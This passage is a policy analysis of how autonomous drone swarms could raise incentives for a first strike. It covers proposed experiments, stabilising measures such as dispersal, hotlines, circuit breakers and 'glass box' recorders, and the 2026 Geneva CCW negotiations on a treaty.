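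People and models responded differently to nuclear threats. British MPs were somewhat more willing to back down after an explicit threat, whereas Payne's models reduced their level of force after only 25% of their opponents' nuclear-level moves. The MPs answered questions about a single decision and were not scored, so the studies' designs could explain the difference. Using the models to predict what people would do would be unwise until researchers put people and models through the same crisis.

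No study has yet combined autonomous weapons, a real choice about whether to strike first and a proper comparison group. A decisive study would put pairs of human teams into the same crisis, with a possible settlement that both prefer to war. Researchers would randomly and separately vary whether the teams' drones need approval to fire, how easily a first strike could destroy the drones, and how long each team has to check a warning. This would help show whether a swarm frightened players because it was autonomous or because it was parked in the open. Each team would also record how likely it thought the other was to attack, which would help distinguish strikes made out of fear from opportunistic ones.

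The designers would need realistic odds for each battle. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board game to compare how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles performed in small battles (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Similar games in which the sides took turns attacking first could provide rough values for p_f and p_s.

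Such a study would need about 200 games with each kind of weapon to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in first strikes from 10% of games to 20%. With five players on each side, that is about 4,000 people, seven times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited, and testing several conditions at once could take more. The European Leadership Network has published a call for governments and funders to pay for experimental games on a larger scale. Researchers could reduce the cost by first running thousands of trial games with language models to find which conditions seem to matter, then testing those with human players.

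## Measures that would weaken the incentive to strike first

Governments can make a first strike less tempting without waiting for such experiments, and they can take some steps without a rival's agreement. Other steps need enemies to cooperate. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that cooperation against surprise attack can serve each side's own security. He wanted forces that could survive an attack, were less prone to accidents and had less to gain from attacking suddenly. On this view, a government should want its rival's forces to be safe as well as its own, because a rival that can safely wait has less reason to strike first.

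In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) doubts that any single measure will be enough and recommends a range, from unilateral steps to formal treaties. An American commission on AI warned in 2021 that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could make crises unstable, but Klare notes that only four of the 756 pages in its report dealt with reducing such dangers.

### Leaving less to gain from a first strike

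If a government scatters its drones among many small sites, one salvo destroys less of the force. It can go further by moving the drones among more shelters than it can fill. In 1979, the United States planned to move 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so an attacker would have had to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying all the missiles.

The MX plan, which President Reagan cancelled in 1981, also ran into a conflict between hiding weapons and reassuring a rival. Soviet leaders might have suspected that the shelters held 300 missiles, so the designers included roof openings to let Soviet satellites check. A state that hides its drones well has the same problem, because its rival may imagine a much larger force than exists.

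Dispersal is expensive mainly because every extra site needs guards, mechanics and power. Hardening also costs money. A concrete shelter makes sense for a bomber or a radar, but a shelter for cheap drones may cost more than the drones themselves. Both measures work best if a government takes them years before a crisis, because moving drones out of their depots during one could look like preparation for an attack.

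Spare command links make it less rewarding to strike headquarters and relay stations. If an attacker has a 90% chance of cutting any one link, having three independent links instead of one raises a force's chance of staying in contact from 10% to 27%. If the attacker's chance is 50% per link, three links raise it from 50% to 88%. The links must be of different kinds, such as a buried cable, a satellite and a radio relay, or one failure may cut them all. Each added link also gives hackers another way in.

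A state gains nothing by cheating on measures like these, because it would only leave its own forces exposed. Cheating becomes a problem when two states agree to keep their forces apart. If each side kept its drones 75 km from a shared border, a drone flying at 150 km/h would need an hour to reach the other side's drones. A jet-powered drone flying at 900 km/h would need only ten minutes, so the distance would have to depend on the type of drone.

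After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel thinned out their forces on either side of a buffer zone in the Sinai, and from 1976 American technicians watched the mountain passes with ground sensors. The two countries have not fought since, although their 1979 peace treaty and American aid are probably the main reasons. Drones would be much harder to count than tanks, and a state could hide a swarm of them in civilian trucks inside the zone, as Ukraine did deep inside Russia.

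States could also agree to keep autonomous weapons away from each other's nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers that would limit encounters between swarms and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military capability. They are probably right about a government that plans to hunt mobile launchers, but one without such plans would give up little. A closed zone around nuclear bases would be easier to check than a promise about target lists, because a drone found inside the zone would be a violation regardless of its software.

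Schelling's argument implies that limits meant to reduce the incentive to strike first can conflict with limits meant to protect civilians. He pointed out that weapons that can be used to punish an enemy's civilians but cannot hit its strategic forces give neither side a reason to strike first. By that standard, a swarm that can reach only power stations is safer in a crisis than one that can destroy airfields, although lawyers and humanitarian groups would much prefer the second.

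### Restoring time to decide

Human control over the use of force has wide support, though its supporters describe it in general terms. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during that November's Geneva conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for states to preserve "meaningful human control". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the draft text diplomats were discussing in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Neither phrase explicitly requires a person to approve each attack, but such a rule would be the strictest way to apply either one.

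Having an operator approve each attack takes time and requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. An operator who spends ten seconds on each decision needs nearly 17 minutes to approve 100 attacks. Armed forces could employ more operators or let one person approve a whole group of targets at once, but a hurried operator approving targets in bulk would provide little oversight. A less restrictive rule would require approval only until fighting has begun. It would cover the first attack, which matters most for pre-emption, and let commanders use the machines' speed afterwards. A state could break either rule by changing a setting.

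Limits on automatic return fire would restrict how much a swarm fired back at an attacker, but would still let it dodge, jam signals and shoot down incoming drones. Supporters of autonomous weapons already claim that machines could hold their fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation.

A simple calculation suggests how strict the limits would have to be. Suppose A's software fires *a* shots for every shot it receives, and B's fires *b*. If one of A's drones fires a single shot by mistake, the exchange ends only if *a* × *b* is less than 1. The total number of shots is then (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 − *a* × *b*).

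| A's return shots per shot received (a) | B's return shots per shot received (b) | Total shots after one mistake by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | Grows until ammunition runs out |

In the third row, B's restraint stops the exchange even though A doubles every shot it receives. But B fares worse than A, because A fires five of the seven shots. An enemy that knew B's limit could also exploit it by attacking on purpose and calling the attack a malfunction.

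Altmann and Sauer mention a harmless case of the same kind. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price at 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so the price rose by about 27% each round. One seller eventually stepped in and stopped the increase.

Military circuit breakers would be a stronger version of these limits. Both sides might program their swarms to stop firing and separate after ten shots in a minute, until commanders had spoken. The exchange imposed such a pause in the flash crash of 2010, but no authority stands above two states to do the same. The bookseller's example suggests that the lack of an authority is only part of the problem, since either side can stop an escalation alone. An authority would add protection for the side that stops first.

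Without that protection, the side that stops must be able to survive an attack if the other side cheats. By Ellsberg's reasoning, the more a government would lose by being hit during the pause, the smaller the chance of cheating it can accept. Dispersal and spare links therefore matter even to a government that relies on agreements, because they make agreements less risky to keep.

A hotline costs less than any of these measures, and it lets one government explain a military movement before the other mistakes it for an attack. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty* by mistake, and US carrier aircraft flew towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, before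 Soviet commanders could take them for an attack on Egypt.

A hotline can't stop the first exchange between two swarms, because a conversation takes minutes, but it might prevent a second. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government can also lie over a hotline, for instance by blaming software for an attack it ordered.

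### Reducing uncertainty about a rival

Governments can reduce false alarms by announcing large exercises in advance. A 1986 agreement reached in Stockholm required 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to give 42 days' notice of exercises in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops, and to invite observers to the largest ones. Observers matter because an attacker can use an exercise as cover, as Egypt did in 1973 when it passed off its preparations for crossing the Suez Canal as routine manoeuvres.

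A similar rule for drones could require a state to give notice before launching more than a certain number near a rival. The armed forces would lose some secrecy and some freedom to train at short notice. Observers could count the drones and see where they flew, but could not tell whether the drones were operating with or without human approval.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries' warships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967, for example, Soviet ships scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. The 1972 agreement banned ships from simulating attacks by aiming their weapons at each other, required them to signal their manoeuvres, and called for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, but it set no limits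 on the size of either navy. Officers from both navies also met every year to go over complaints.

Horowitz suggests that states notify each other and share information about autonomous systems, especially those already deployed. They might announce where uncrewed vessels will patrol, agree on signals that identify them, and set up a channel for reporting malfunctions. A drone that strays across a border has no crew to question, and Horowitz points out that it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident. States that regularly report small failures in peacetime could be more believable when they report one in a crisis.

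Horowitz expects the proposed agreement to work best in peacetime and credits the 1972 agreement with only a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict. The 1972 agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions, such as in February 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their route. A state that discloses how its systems fail may also help an enemy defeat them or a competitor build better ones, and Horowitz expects Washington to be especially wary of helping China. He would start by sharing safety methods that don't improve a weapon's performance, similar to the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but says it is unclear how this would work for AI.

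Altmann and Sauer's "glass box" is meant to show whether a person was in control. Each weapon would carry a secure recorder that stored all sensor and control data exchanged between the weapon and its operators. If other states suspected an illegal autonomous attack, they could ask for the records, which the accused state would give in encrypted form to an international monitoring body. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchain-style databases could make tampering harder. For instance, a weapon could immediately send the monitors a short digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if someone later altered the record.

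Random inspections of attack records could catch a state that regularly attacked without human approval. If 5% of its attacks lacked approval and inspectors checked 60 records, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Inspections would be much less useful against a state that did not use its autonomous mode until the first morning of a war, because there would be no earlier violations to find.

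A state could build some drones without recorders or feed false data into those it installs. Many attack drones destroy themselves on impact, so they would have to transmit their records first, and the radio signal would give away their position. That would remove one of the main advantages of drones that need no link to a pilot.

### What governments have agreed

The broadest agreement so far is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Horowitz, who was working at the Pentagon at the time, counts 60 endorsing countries. These countries promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't provide for inspections, and neither Russia nor China had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The first version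 also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text in November 2023.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could grow into a wider agreement, because the United States usually opposes limits on its capabilities but seems willing to accept this one. However, the states most likely to automate that decision are those that fear losing their leaders in a first strike, and they may refuse to join. The statement also doesn't cover conventional swarms or AI that assesses warnings for the person who decides.

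The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. Until 2026 its expert group had instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding, according to United Nations (2025). The group agreed its final report on 4 September 2026. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the text defines these weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

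A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol quickly. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair one of the conference's committees proposed a slower timetable of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028.

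When the conference ended before dawn on 21 November 2026, its parties had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and had put off deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

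Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections, Jurist reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. It largely wants states to set their own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly, as ones that act without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few if any weapons now in use meet all these criteria, so China could support such a ban and keep nearly all its weapons. It also joined the consensus in Geneva, which required the agreement of every party.

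Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, blames Russian objections, while Jurist and Løvold hold both powers responsible. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but his detailed account fits both versions because it describes the two governments weakening the text all week and Russia holding out longest on the final night.

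The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the experts must now draft a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. But Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding instrument.

### Whether a ban would help

Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on deploying and using weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human involvement. They argue that a ban would address the legal, ethical and strategic problems together, whereas a code of conduct would not improve stability. It would prohibit a military practice without restricting civilian AI and robotics, much as the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers left other lasers legal. If rival states complied, a person would have to make the life-and-death decisions that a swarm's software would otherwise make in a fraction of a second.

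The comparison with blinding lasers is weak, because armed forces had little use for them. Verification is a more serious problem. Altmann and Sauer reject a temporary moratorium partly because states could so easily break it, but states could break a ban just as easily. They answer that a ban might benefit governments enough that they would pay for proper verification. However, their main proposal for verifying a ban, the glass box, works only after an attack.

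A ban might also leave much of the first-strike advantage in place. Hughes's salvo equation has no term for whether a person or a machine picks the target, and the drones that destroyed Russian bombers in June 2025 had remote pilots. But a ban could reduce the number of drones that get through, because defenders can jam a pilot's radio link. In the earlier example, 30 accurate shots overwhelmed ten units that could together stop 20. If jamming disabled half of the attacking drones, only 15 shots would arrive and the defenders could stop them all. This benefit is already shrinking, because both armies in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable does limit the drones' range.

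Jamming also makes cheating on a ban more valuable. A country that trusted the ban might rely on jammers and buy fewer guns and interceptors. A rival that had secretly kept an autonomous mode could then switch it on and attack a country with almost no defence against it. A surprise violation could therefore achieve more if the ban had been working well, unless states kept defences that worked against both remotely piloted and autonomous drones.

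The campaign for a treaty has concentrated on protecting people, especially civilians, for good humanitarian reasons. But a treaty that banned only weapons that target people would still permit swarms built to destroy drones, radars and missile launchers, and those swarms are the ones most likely to make a government strike first. To reduce that incentive, negotiators would also need to limit where such swarms can be based and what they may attack.

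Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue it outside the CCW, so that no single state can block it. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, and most states joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three might still discourage exports and make the weapons less respectable, but it would do little to reassure any of them about the other two.
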